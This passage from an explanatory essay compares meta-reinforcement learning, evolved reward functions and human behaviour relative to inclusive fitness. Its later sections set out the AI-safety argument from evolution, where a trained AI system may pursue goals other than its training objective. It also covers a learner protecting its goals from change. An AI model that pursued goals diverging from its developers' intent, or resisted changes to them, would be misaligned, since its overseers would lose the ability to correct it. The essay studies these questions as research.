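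The method also needs correct rewards in the rare levels and some way of producing those levels. In the maze games, it could work even if the original training levels never separated the goals, as long as the adversary's edits could create levels that did. In the sphere task, the adversary would need to be able to create bad partners. If it could change only the landscape and the order of the spheres, every partner would still be an expert, and following the partner would always be correct.

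## How an evolutionary objective reaches the individual

The agent in the sphere task lost reward when it followed a bad partner, and every lost point appeared in its input. An animal receives no comparable input when its choices harm its fitness. The table compares RL² and the prefrontal model with natural selection.

| | RL² | Prefrontal model | Natural selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes slowly | Network weights | Synapses in the prefrontal network | Gene frequencies in a population |
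| What changes fast | Hidden state | Prefrontal activity | Synapses and activity in each animal's brain |
| What the slow process selects for | Total reward per lifetime | Reward, through dopamine's prediction errors | Inclusive fitness |
| What signal the fast learner receives | The same reward, at every step | Recent rewards, through the senses or dopamine | Hunger, pain, pleasure and other inherited signals |

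In RL² and the prefrontal model, the fast learner receives the same rewards that drive the slow process. But an animal cannot sense how many copies of its genes will reach the next generation, and some effects of its choices on fitness come only after its death. It instead inherits a set of rewards and punishments, such as the pleasant taste of sugar and the pain of a burn.

Genes build these responses, so natural selection shapes the reward signal as well as the brain that learns from it. But in RL², a person writes the reward function, and outer training changes only the learner.

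### Selecting a reward

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, treat this kind of selection as a search for the best reward function, a rule that assigns a reward to each situation. The search needs a learner with a fixed way of learning, a set of candidate reward functions, a range of environments, and a fitness function that scores whole lives. The learner spends its life trying to increase its reward and never sees its fitness score. The best reward function is the one whose learners achieve the highest average fitness:

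r* = argmax_r E_{E∼P} E_{h∼⟨A(r),E⟩} [ F(h) ]

Here r is a reward function, E is an environment drawn from the distribution P, and A(r) is the learner using r. The learner's life in E produces a history h, whose fitness is F(h).

One candidate is a reward function that copies fitness, such as one point for every birth. The best reward function in the set can't do worse than this one. The experiments tested whether another could do better.

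In the first, an agent lived for 75,000 steps in a grid of 36 cells, with food in one corner and water in another. The two corners varied from one life to the next. A meal kept hunger away for one step and added one point of fitness. Water added nothing, but a thirsty agent could not eat, and after a drink, thirst returned with a probability of 10% at each step. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which gave a value to every combination of hunger and thirst. The best one was:

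| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent was hungry most of the time, so the first row mattered most. In that row, thirst lowered the reward by an extra 0.04 per step, although it has no direct effect on fitness. Every reward function that did better than the best fitness-based one (which could distinguish only between hungry and not hungry) also penalized thirst. When the penalty was too large, the agent didn't eat often enough.

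An agent with a fitness-based reward could also learn to drink, but only by discovering that drinking makes a later meal possible. The thirst penalty gives an agent an immediate reason to drink. The reward function captured what was true in every environment, but the agent still had to learn where the water was, because that differed between lives.

In another experiment, food came only in closed boxes, and the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 of an agent's 20,000 steps. Nothing the agent did during those steps could raise its fitness. But the best reward function gave a hungry agent −0.01 when a box was opening and −0.05 otherwise, so the agent spent that time opening boxes. When the food arrived, it began eating at close to its full rate. An agent with a fitness-based reward started learning to get food from boxes only at that point.

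A third experiment, from 2010, produced the largest difference. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, put a simulated bird in a grid with three dead-end corridors and a worm at the end of one of them. Whenever the bird ate the worm, a new one appeared in one of the other two corridors. The bird could not see a worm until it reached it. It planned its moves with a model of the world that it learned from experience, but the model took no account of where it had already looked. The reward function could combine two terms:

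r = β_F × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β_c × (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since the bird last made the same move from the same place. The second term therefore rewards moves that the bird has not made recently.

| Reward | β_F | β_c | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (random movement) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

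The bird rewarded only for eating usually got stuck, because its faulty model predicted food in places where the bird had found some before. Under the best reward the search found, a move the bird had not made for 100 steps was worth 0.98, while eating added only 0.147. This reward mainly encouraged the bird to vary its moves, even though the search had selected only for eating.

### Why a limited learner needs a different goal

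Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, attribute the result to the learner's limitations. They put a human designer in place of evolution and ask when an agent should have a different goal from its designer's. Bratman, Singh and colleagues point out in *Strong Mitigation* that an ordinary reward function both evaluates the agent's behaviour and guides the agent. The best reward for evaluating an agent may not be the best for guiding it.

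To vary one limitation at a time, Sorg and colleagues let the bird see the worm but limited how many steps ahead it could plan. Suppose the worm is eight steps away and the bird plans only three. If only eating earns reward, every plan is worth zero and the bird chooses at random. A reward for neglected moves makes some three-step plans better than others, and following the better ones takes the bird through the corridors systematically.

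This extra reward made no difference to a bird that could not plan, since it moved at random. It also didn't help a bird that could plan eight or more steps ahead, because that bird could always find a route to the worm. Between these extremes it helped a great deal, sometimes as much as two more steps of planning would. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent with no limitations would gain nothing from having a different goal.

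When the worm was hidden again, the best reward only partly made up for the bird's faulty model. The bird ate about 65% as many worms as an agent that remembered which corridors it had already checked.

In a different grid, the limitation was a dark room whose two cells looked identical to the agent. An agent rewarded only for eating kept entering and leaving the room on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other. The best reward penalized the agent for being in places that its model predicted badly. This made the agent take the long way round and raised the number of worms eaten per 1,000 steps from 14 to 90. The same reward worked well in a second environment, which had a strong wind that the model could not predict.

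The economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, whom Singh and colleagues quote, make a similar argument about people. They argue that an agent with a perfect understanding of the world would do best by trying to maximize its number of descendants, but that an agent without that understanding does better if it also values intermediate steps such as eating and having sex.

In these experiments, the search could have selected a reward identical to fitness, but a different reward led to higher fitness. So if an animal's goals differ from fitness, that doesn't prove that selection worked poorly. But the best reward depends on the learner and the range of environments. If the boxes had stayed empty, the agent would presumably have kept opening them all its life. A bird that kept the reward suited to three-step planning after learning to plan nine steps ahead would probably waste time on neglected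 moves.

The experiments are very small and use meals as a proxy for offspring. The researchers chose the candidate rewards partly because they expected those rewards to help. The results show that selection can favour indirect rewards, but not how any particular human drive evolved.

### Learning the reward in larger systems

Trying every candidate is feasible only in small problems, as *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards* points out, so later work uses more efficient searches. In *Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards*, Pappalardo, Santos and Ramele (2024) adapted RL² for this purpose. Their recurrent network observes another agent as it learns and sets that agent's reward at every step. The agent begins each lifetime with random weights and has 4,000 steps to learn a task with a simulated robot arm. Outer training adjusts the recurrent network to increase the total task reward that these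 agents earn over their lifetimes.

On new variations of a familiar task, agents with these learned rewards succeeded more often than agents trained on detailed, human-designed rewards. The recurrent network had access to those detailed rewards only through outer training. In the tests, its input contained little information about the task beyond whether the agent had succeeded. This setup is closer to an animal's situation than RL² is, because the signal the learner receives differs from the slow process's objective.

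Other projects use evolutionary algorithms. *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) evolves how an agent's rewards change with age, starting from three components that correspond to stages of child development. *Habitats* (2026) evolves only short programs that compute rewards. A successful program survives along with the policy an agent learned from it, whereas an animal's offspring inherit its appetites but not its experience.

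### Three levels in one animal

The prefrontal theory adds a third level. In the experiments of Hattori and colleagues, a thirsty mouse chooses between two water spouts. Over many generations, selection has made water rewarding to thirsty mice. Over weeks of practice, changes in the mouse's synapses make it better at using recent results, and if Wang and colleagues are right, dopamine drives those changes. From one trial to the next, activity in the cortex keeps track of which spout has been giving water.

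In this arrangement, an objective can change twice before it affects behaviour. The rewards an animal inherits can differ from fitness, which is how a person can enjoy a harmful drug. The goals its cortex acquires can also differ from those rewards. For example, someone may refuse the drug for fear of addiction, even though their brain would reward taking it.

Adam Scholl, in *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*, found it notable that the second gap so rarely leads to disaster. One commenter replied that humanity is such a disaster, since evolution selected people for inclusive fitness and hardly anyone can define it. But that is an example of the first gap, because people's goals could be far from fitness yet close to what their brains reward. Another commenter doubted that a failure inside the brain would look like a breakdown. People with unusual goals still need food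 and allies, so the sign of such a failure might simply be that human goals are more varied than genes can explain.

### Byrnes's steered optimizer

Steven Byrnes did not find the comparison between the brain and meta-RL helpful. *Mesa-Optimizers vs “Steered Optimizers”* (Byrnes, 2020) contrasts two ways a slow or simple process can produce a capable planner. In the first, described in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, training searches through possible algorithms, perhaps over millions of runs, and nobody knows in advance which one will come out. In the second, which can work within one long lifetime, a learning algorithm is present from the start, and another system monitors it as it runs and steers it with rewards or other signals.

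Byrnes thinks the neocortex is a steered optimizer of this kind, and that older brain regions beneath it steer it. When someone tries a new food and loves it, those regions send a signal that gives the neocortex a new goal, and the person may make elaborate plans to eat the food again. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* presents a later version of this view, in which a mostly hardwired "steering subsystem" determines what a general learning system has to learn.

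Byrnes disagrees with Wang and colleagues mainly about where the fast learning algorithm comes from. In their theory, reward training produces it during the animal's life, whereas in Byrnes's the animal inherits it and rewards only direct it. Wang's simulated networks needed far more problems than Harlow's monkeys did, which supports Byrnes. But the mice in Hattori's experiment were slower to learn to use past rewards when the researchers blocked changes in their synapses, so practice does seem to improve the way an animal learns from reward. Both theories could be right if the cortex starts with a general learning algorithm and training adapts it to particular kinds of task.

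The theories also differ in how much continuing guidance the learner needs. A steered optimizer keeps receiving signals that can change its goals. Wang's networks kept adapting after reward had stopped changing their weights, which suggests that a trained cortex could manage for some time without steering. But the networks adapted only to the kind of task they had practised, and an animal's synapses, unlike the networks' weights, never stop changing.

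Byrnes accepts that the brain fits both descriptions, because evolution searched for the whole brain's algorithm and one part of the brain steers another. The objection therefore concerns the two lower levels, and natural selection remains the slowest process.

Byrnes had suggested that a neocortex fully aligned with its steering would be a hedonist, wanting whatever the brain rewards. Thomas Kwa replied in the comments that a learner shaped by several processes could take its goal from any of them. Evolution produced humans and humans train AI models, so a model could in principle pursue the goals of either, or of its own training algorithm. Similarly, a person could try to maximize pleasure, following the brain's rewards, or fitness, following evolution.

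A steered learner that understands its own steering can try to control it. Byrnes gives the example of a person who avoids a drug because taking it would create a new goal. Byrnes would also want to keep the goal of improving the world even if it stopped feeling rewarding, but would not mind losing a taste for chocolate. An RL² agent with frozen weights has no reason to protect its goals this way, because no later reward can change its weights.

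### Pain as a check on planning

Gwern Branwen's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes animals as one example of a system with two levels of optimization. The outer level is slow and wasteful, but it measures the outcome that ultimately matters, such as reproduction for an animal or bankruptcy for a company. The inner level learns much faster from a measure that may be wrong. If following the inner measure leads to bad enough outcomes, the outer level eventually removes the system that uses it.

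Branwen's example from AI is a group of 30 agents that DeepMind trained to play capture the flag in a video game. Winning a match was the real objective, but one result gives very little information about thousands of moves. Each agent therefore learned from internal rewards for events within the game, such as capturing a flag. These rewards were imperfect, because an agent could collect points while its team lost. After each set of matches, the programme replaced weak agents with copies of better ones and altered the copies, including their internal rewards. Selection thus acted on the rewards, and ordinary reinforcement learning used them to train each agent, much as in the experiments of Singh and colleagues.

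Branwen then asks why pain has to hurt, when a neutral warning could carry the same information. People who cannot feel pain, for example because of leprosy, often injure themselves badly. Researchers built gloves and socks that warned such patients of dangerous heat or pressure, but the patients ignored the warnings when stopping was inconvenient. When the researchers added electric shocks, patients switched the device off before doing something dangerous and switched it on again afterward.

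On this account, pain acts as an outer objective within a single life. A person can decide to bear pain for a good reason but can't decide that it no longer counts. Suppose someone runs across burning sand towards an oasis. The pain keeps counting against the plan until the plan changes. If the plan could make the running feel pleasant, nothing would correct the runner when the oasis turned out not to exist.

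The sphere agent could carry on as if its lost points did not matter, whereas pain forces its way into the decision.

Pain is still only a proxy for fitness, although it is harder to override. It tracks damage to the body, which is only one influence on fitness. Chronic pain can continue for years without preventing any injury. Childbirth is extremely painful, though few events contribute more directly to reproduction. Branwen's account explains why a planner needs some signals that it can't edit, but those signals can be wrong.

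### Selection, gradients and genomes

The outer algorithm in RL² also differs from natural selection in using gradients to adjust each weight separately. An animal with one helpful mutation and two harmful ones survives or dies with all three, so the helpful one becomes more common only over many animals. Branwen compares this to running a business whose only feedback is whether it goes bankrupt. In the tests Branwen cites, gradient-based reinforcement learning needed between a third and a tenth as much experience as an evolutionary method, and even less on harder problems.

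In reinforcement learning, the value of one position depends on the positions that can follow it, so an algorithm can pass credit backwards from the final reward. No equation of this kind links a parent's fitness to its child's, so evolution has to assign credit through survival. *AGAR* (2026), which concerns the evolution of computer programs, argues that this difference does not come from how often the two processes receive reward, since reinforcement learning often works with a single reward at the end of an attempt.

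This difference explains the slowness of evolution better than it explains why animals lack a fitness signal. An RL² agent trained with an evolutionary algorithm would still receive its reward at every step. Animals lack a fitness signal because fitness is hard to observe. Offspring arrive at most a few times in a life, long after most of the choices that led to them, and inclusive fitness also depends on what happens to relatives.

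A simulation can remove this obstacle because the computer can read every genome and count every survivor. Real animals have only rough cues to kinship, such as smell or having grown up in the same nest. In *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025), one reward gives an agent a point for each living relative, multiplied by the share of their genes that match. An agent with two living relatives at a given step, one matching half its genes and the other a quarter, would receive 0.75 from them.

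Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, stresses that the animals of one generation perform billions of steps of learning between them, but what they learned is lost when they die. Selection keeps only a slight change in the balance of inherited traits. Pope uses this to argue against comparing evolution with the training of AI systems, whose weights keep what they learn. The objection applies less to the comparison with RL², because its hidden state also starts empty in each lifetime. But humans fit this pattern of loss less well than other animals, since they pass on a great deal through teaching and writing.

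Finally, a genome has to grow a brain, while outer training sets every weight in a network directly. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, or less than a gigabyte of information. A human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, and a list of which neurons they connect would be several hundred thousand times as large as the genome. Genes can therefore specify general rules for growth and learning, but most of the detail has to come from development and experience.

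This also limits the goals that genes can supply. Byrnes points out that a programmer can't simply write "maximize paperclips" into an AI that builds its understanding of the world from scratch, because it starts with no concept of a paperclip. A newborn likewise has no concept of a gene or a grandchild, but it does have taste receptors that respond to sugar, so genes can make sweetness rewarding from birth.

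## Do humans relate to fitness as these agents relate to reward?

Genes that make sugar taste good can spread even though none of their carriers cares about spreading them. Tooby and Cosmides (1992), in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, generalised this into a principle that became central to evolutionary psychology: "Individual organisms are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers." Selection can only favour inherited mechanisms that worked well on average for earlier generations. It cannot adjust an animal's behaviour to its current situation, so the animal keeps using those mechanisms even where they no longer work.

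LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* gives the example of taste. If human taste were aimed at fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few micronutrients would start finding lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers disgusting. They still like cheeseburgers because their taste is adapted to an earlier environment.

Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, stresses that calling a trait an adaptation implies that particular features of past environments lasted long enough for selection to shape the trait around them. It doesn't imply that the trait still raises fitness, just as a network's high score on its training tasks doesn't guarantee a high score on different ones. On this view, we should expect people to often fail to maximize fitness in conditions their ancestors never met, and family size is the obvious place to check.

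### Do small families pay off later?

Vining (1986), in *Social versus reproductive success*, reviewed evidence that people in modern urban societies with more wealth, success and measured ability had fewer children. Sociobiologists had expected people, like other animals, to use favourable conditions to leave more descendants. The relationship was positive only for generations that had their children between 1935 and 1960, when fertility was rising, and sociobiologists had mostly cited those generations.

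Having fewer children doesn't by itself show that people fail to maximize fitness. Parents who have fewer children and put more time and money into each might end up with more great-grandchildren, if the extra investment helped their children raise families of their own.

Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, tested this idea. They started with 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden between 1915 and 1929, and used national registers to find their biological descendants up to the end of 2009. For each person they estimated

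F = Σ_i r_i v_i

where the sum runs over all living descendants. Here r_i is the descendant's relatedness to that person (1/2 for a child, 1/4 for a grandchild, 1/8 for a great-grandchild), and v_i is the number of further children the descendant can expect to have, given age, sex and family size so far. Suppose someone's children are past childbearing, two grandchildren can each expect one more child, and a newborn great-granddaughter can expect 1.8. The estimate is then 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.125 × 1.8 = 0.725.

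The table compares people who grew up in families of seven or more children to those from families of one or two, adjusting for the parents' social position and other early circumstances.

| Outcome | Difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| School marks | −0.33 |
| Entering university | −0.96 |
| Family income | −0.21 |
| Number of children | +0.05 |
| Estimated fitness | +0.12 |

People from small families did better at school and earned more, and part of this advantage lasted into the next two generations. But they did not leave more descendants. (The difference in number of children is small enough to be chance.)

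The researchers also looked at the family sizes that people in the study chose. If having fewer children led to more descendants in later generations, estimated fitness should peak at a moderate number of children and then fall. Instead, it rose in a nearly straight line, even for the largest families. The correlation was 0.84, but it is high partly because every extra child starts a new line of descent, so the lack of a peak is more informative. These people had an average of 1.7 children, far below the number that would have maximized their fitness.

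The study covers one starting generation in one part of Sweden and has no genetic data. It is also observational, so people who had many children may have differed from others in health or in their desire for children, and their descendants may have inherited those differences. Still, the results give little support to the idea that these parents were maximizing their long-term fitness by having fewer children.

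The Swedish data also fit Vining's exception. The people in the study had their first child at about 26 on average, and most of them reached that age between 1935 and 1960. Those from high-status homes had slightly more children than those from the homes of unskilled workers. In the next generation, that family background no longer made a difference to the number of children.

### Why people limit their families

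A simple explanation is that contraception separated sex from reproduction too recently for selection to respond. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* lists this as the "adaptive lag" hypothesis. Another hypothesis, which Goodman and colleagues attribute to the anthropologist Hillard Kaplan, is that selection made people strive for wealth and status, and weigh them against having more children, because wealth and status used to predict whether children would survive and reproduce. In a modern economy, a child needs a long and costly education to compete for status, but nearly all children survive without it. Status has thus become a stand-in goal that no longer leads to more descendants, as the Swedish data show.

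Other changes make it harder to support a large family. *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* points out that children in modern economies no longer help to produce food or income, and that parents have fewer relatives nearby to help them.

Deliberate limits on family size are much older than modern contraception. Kaj Sotala (2023), in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, cites evidence on foraging societies from an anthropology of childhood. The Aché of Paraguay killed about a fifth of their children. Among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 of the 141 births in one study ended in infanticide. Foragers, who have to carry small children from place to place, tend to have smaller families than farmers, who can put children to work. People therefore seem to have weighed children against other things for a very long time. This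 doesn't show that they were ignoring fitness, because parents who could feed only two children may have raised more to adulthood by not trying to raise three.

Human behavioural ecologists, who study how behaviour affects survival and reproduction in particular environments, object that evolutionary psychologists often assume a mismatch without measuring it. Stulp, Sear and Barrett (2016), in *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I*, argue that a new environment can change people's behaviour without lowering their fitness, in which case the behaviour is not maladaptive. Human behavioural ecologists start by assuming that people are flexible enough to find behaviour that raises their fitness, then use data on births to find where that assumption fails. Stulp and colleagues accept that it fails in the Swedish study.

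Even so, they agree with Tooby and Cosmides that no organism has a general-purpose mechanism for maximizing fitness. People do not, for example, plan five generations ahead. Both schools think people don't aim at fitness, but they disagree about how well inherited mechanisms still serve it.

Natural selection has not stopped either. Goodman and colleagues reported in 2012 that more than half of the world's population lived with fertility below 2.1 children per woman, roughly the rate that keeps a population stable. But Stulp and colleagues stress that selection depends on relative fitness. If most couples have one child, any inherited tendency to have two will become more common, even while the population shrinks.

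### Four premises

Writers on AI safety use these facts in an argument by analogy. Evolution selected humans for fitness, but humans pursue other things, so an AI system trained on one objective may also end up pursuing something else. The argument depends on several premises, and different critics reject different ones.

| Premise | Main critic | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution selected humans for inclusive fitness | Kaj Sotala | It selected for a changing set of traits, and fitness measures how strongly |
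| Humans do not pursue fitness | Shoshannah Tekofsky | Some people do, within the limits of their emotions |
| By evolution's objective, this is a failure | Jacob Cannell | Humans have been enormously successful |
| AI training is enough like evolution | Quintin Pope | Evolution shapes a learning process that starts afresh in every person |

In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Nate Soares (2022) uses imaginary offers to defend the premise that humans do not pursue fitness. Suppose someone offers to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a device that is better at the useful things it does, such as leading you to safe places with plenty of food, without making you less attractive to mates. A fitness maximizer would accept, but Soares expects most people to refuse. A more extreme offer is to kill you and use your atoms to build something that spreads your genes as effectively as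 possible. Soares also doubts that parents would stop loving children who somehow gave up their genomes.

Soares considers it a separate and more debatable claim that a powerful AI system would produce a bad future if it valued human goals only as much as people value fitness. In ordinary life, caring about one's children is close to pursuing fitness. Soares thinks the two diverge at extremes, which a powerful system could reach.

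Tekofsky replied in the comments on Soares's essay that some people base their major decisions on the number and quality of their children. They may not take every opportunity, because fear and other emotions limit what they can bring themselves to do. Ben Pace answered that real fitness maximizers would behave very differently with modern medicine. Rich women would pay others to carry their embryos and might have thousands of children. Tekofsky thought a social backlash would make this a poor strategy.

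Part of this dispute is about the word "maximizer". One behavioural test of whether people pursue fitness itself is to take away whatever usually accompanies having descendants. Egg and sperm donation let people have genetic descendants without sex, family life or the company of children, but most people who want children want to raise them. As Thomas Kwa pointed out in the same discussion, the average woman who wants children does not try to donate as many eggs as she can or persuade her male relatives to donate sperm.

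### Success by which measure?

Jacob Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, accepts that people mostly do not think about fitness but considers this irrelevant. He measures success by the number of copies of a species' genes. If an ordinary species of great ape scores 1, humans score more than 10,000. He would count it as a real failure if a species became too clever to reproduce and died out, but the archaeological record contains no evidence of this, such as ruined cities built by intelligent dinosaurs. Cannell adds that some people, such as nobles preoccupied with their bloodlines, have consciously pursued something like fitness. If other motives for having children failed, genes that made people more likely to do this would spread.

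Critics replied that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whether or not the total number of genes grows. The commenter TekhneMakre described a gene that gives its carriers slightly more offspring than their neighbours, although every copy slightly lowers the number of offspring for the whole species. The gene spreads until everyone has it, even if the species then dies out. In a less extreme textbook example from Sotala's essay, bushes that grow trunks shade and replace their neighbours, but once every plant has a trunk, each has less energy left for fruit than the bushes had.

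Cannell answered that selection also acts between groups and species, and that humans are a success by any reasonable measure. TekhneMakre thought selection between species was too weak to define the objective, and that Cannell had picked an extreme result and then called it the target.

The disagreement is easier to assess if we separate the score from the regret, which is the difference between the score and the best available score. An RL² agent can earn far more than an untrained network and still earn much less than it could. Similarly, the human population is enormous, yet the average person in the Swedish study had far fewer children than would have maximized their fitness. Population size also doesn't show what individuals pursue, because farming and medicine would have raised the numbers of any species that enjoyed sex and looked after its young.

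### Is fitness a target at all?

Sotala questions whether selection has a single objective. Suppose each moth in a sooty city lays 300 eggs. If 1% of light moths' young survive and 1.33% of dark moths' young survive, light moths have a fitness of 3 and dark moths a fitness of 4. Starting from equal numbers, dark moths will outnumber light ones by about 7.5 to 1 after seven generations, because (4/3)⁷ ≈ 7.5. When the air becomes clean again, selection favours light moths instead. Sotala concludes that selection acted first for dark colouring and then for light, and that fitness only measures how strongly it did so.

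If that is right, we should ask whether people still have the traits that selection favoured, and Sotala thinks they mostly do. People want to have sex, have children and look after them, among many other things. In one 2022 survey, 78% of people either had children or wanted them. People who choose not to have children are following other desires that selection also favoured.

One commenter objected that selection did not choose the colours at random. It favoured whichever colour helped the moths survive and reproduce, so survival and reproduction explain both changes. Meta-reinforcement learning supports this reply. In a bandit task, outer training strengthens pulling the left arm in some lifetimes and the right arm in others. Reward is the objective in both cases and explains both effects. These reversals are why a learner develops at all.

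In reply, Sotala distinguishes two versions of the argument from evolution. The weaker version, which Sotala accepts, is that drives keep operating after their effects on fitness have changed, whatever first made them useful. The stronger version is that people now behave in ways completely disconnected from what selection favoured, and the evidence on children counts against it. Soares's argument doesn't depend on evolution wanting anything. Soares agrees that it can't, and adds that people would hardly care if it could.

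### A fresh learner in a new world

Pope accepts that human values differ greatly from fitness but denies that this is evidence about AI. A typical worry about AI involves a system that developers train in one environment and then use in another. Evolution, by contrast, shaped a learning process and a set of inherited rewards, and each person then learned values from scratch. Someone born in a modern city is the result of a new training run, with the old design but different data.

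Evolution also has far less control over the result than an AI developer. If a brain makes two updates per second, it makes about 1.2 billion in 20 years, while selection acts on the genes once. Pope argues that no sensible developer would give the inner process so much more computation than the outer one and leave it unsupervised. Ordinary training adjusts a model's own weights, and the model can learn about human values while training is still shaping it. Our ancestors had no concept of inclusive fitness, so selection could not favour rewards that made people care about it.

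James Payor disagreed with Pope in the comments on Soares's essay, arguing that gradient descent has no access to a separate values module either, since it makes whatever small changes improve the results. He also thought that ancestral humans did keep track of things like how many descendants they had and how powerful their family was. Pope replied that these ideas are related to fitness but not the same as it, and that people do tend to value them more than fitness itself. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects more generally that even a complete explanation of one historical case would not make the case useless as evidence, because otherwise hardly any argument from past cases would hold up.

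Pope's description of humans also fits a meta-reinforcement learning agent, which learns afresh in each new task using an inherited way of learning. When the guide through the coloured spheres was wrong from the start, the agent followed it and learned the wrong route within that lifetime. Learning afresh therefore doesn't guarantee that a learner's goals will suit its new environment. Pope's objection applies much more strongly to comparisons between humans and systems that don't learn anew in each task.

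### Two gaps

The argument from evolution concerns how far people diverge from fitness, not how far they diverge from their own reward signals. What is rewarding often differs from what improves fitness. Someone who enjoys sex while using contraception is following an inherited reward that, in this case, does nothing for fitness. Refusing an addictive drug means turning down a reward, but it probably protects fitness.

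Adam Scholl was struck by how rarely the gap inside the brain leads to failures that kill the organism. Participants in the discussion considered whether addiction and anorexia might be exceptions.

One of them described drug use as the mind getting dopamine without doing anything useful. Another replied that this was a failure at the level of evolution, not inside the brain. That seems right for the drug's initial appeal, because the user is following a strong reward signal that the drug has separated from any benefit. If the user then wants to stop, their plans also conflict with the reward, so one addiction can involve both a gap between fitness and reward and a gap between reward and plans.

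Anorexia is a better candidate for a failure inside the brain. Scholl suggested that a goal of thinness might become strong enough to override nearly every other goal. A commenter objected that few people with anorexia starve to death and that many of the deaths are suicides, which a goal of thinness doesn't explain. Another suggestion in the discussion was that the illness changes the reward itself, since food can become repulsive even to someone who doesn't want to die. Nobody offered clinical evidence to decide between these conjectures.

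Death may be the wrong test. One participant proposed looking instead for people whose choices consistently bring them little dopamine reward. People should make such choices less often over time, as the reward system reinforces anything that feels better. But an ascetic who avoids every temptation gives the reward system nothing else to reinforce, and approval from fellow ascetics may be enough to sustain the habit. Similarly, the bandit networks that never tried the uncertain arm could not learn from its rewards.

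Sotala suggested that the gap inside the brain might usually stay small because the brain's slow learning process seems to work over days. It can therefore correct a bad habit fairly soon, whereas evolution needs many generations to respond to a change in the environment. Scholl was not convinced that such corrections would remain reliable in more powerful systems.

### Contraception and the bad guide

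Contraception looks like a human version of the sphere agent's mistake. In both cases, a capable learner keeps pursuing something that used to accompany the outer objective, even though it no longer does. The table adds two other cases, including the bandit player that was certain its arms paid either 25% or 75% of the time.

| Learner | Outer objective | What it keeps choosing | What it can observe |
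|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with a bad guide | Reward | The guide's route | A lost point at nearly every sphere |
| Person using contraception | Inclusive fitness | Sex without pregnancy | Pleasure and closeness, but no signal of fitness |
| Person addicted to a drug | Inclusive fitness | The drug | Strong reward, and often harm to health |
| Bandit player with a false belief | Reward | The arm that pays 60% | Its own wins, but not what the other arm pays |

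The sphere agent received an accurate signal of its losses but did not act on it. A person using contraception does act on their reward signals, but those signals no longer match fitness, so the gap is mainly between the reward signal and the outer objective. That person is more like the simulated agents of Singh and colleagues, which inherited a reward for opening boxes and would probably have kept opening them even if the boxes had stayed empty for life.

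The human case is clearer in one respect. The sphere agent may have wanted reward and falsely believed that its guide was right. A similar mistake can't explain why people use contraception, because they know that it prevents pregnancy and use it for that reason. They could still believe that having fewer children will leave them more descendants in the end, but few give that as their reason, and the Swedish data suggest that they would be wrong.

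Another difference is that the sphere agent's weights were frozen, whereas selection continues to act on people. Suppose that 5% of a population has an inherited desire for children that leads to three per couple, while other couples have 1.7. If every child inherited its parents' type and the groups never mixed, the first group would become the majority after six generations, or roughly 150 years. In reality, family size is inherited much less exactly, so the change would take longer, and culture or technology could reverse it.

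A better comparison involves information that arrives too late to shape the learner. Grigsby and colleagues' standard walking agents received a new reward as an input but failed to follow it, because reward had never indicated what they should do in training. Similarly, people can now learn what inclusive fitness is and calculate how to increase it. None of their ancestors could, so selection could not favour people who used this information, and most people who learn about it don't change their behaviour.

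But people have always been able to count their grandchildren, as Payor's objection implies. Among the Swedes, the number of grandchildren correlated at 0.97 with estimated fitness, although it may have been a poorer guide when many children died young. The lack of a concept of fitness therefore can't fully explain why the desire for grandchildren doesn't dominate human life. Delay, which Pope also mentions, is probably part of the reason. Food and sex are rewarding at once, while most grandchildren arrive after their grandparents have made nearly all their own decisions about having children.

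Researchers could build a closer model of the human case by combining two existing designs. One process would select a reward signal for its effect on fitness, and a fast learner would train on that signal without observing fitness. The researchers would then change the environment so that the signal and fitness required different behaviour, and add the fitness score to the learner's input. If the learner kept following the old signal after it had learned to predict the score, it would resemble a person who understands evolution and still uses contraception.
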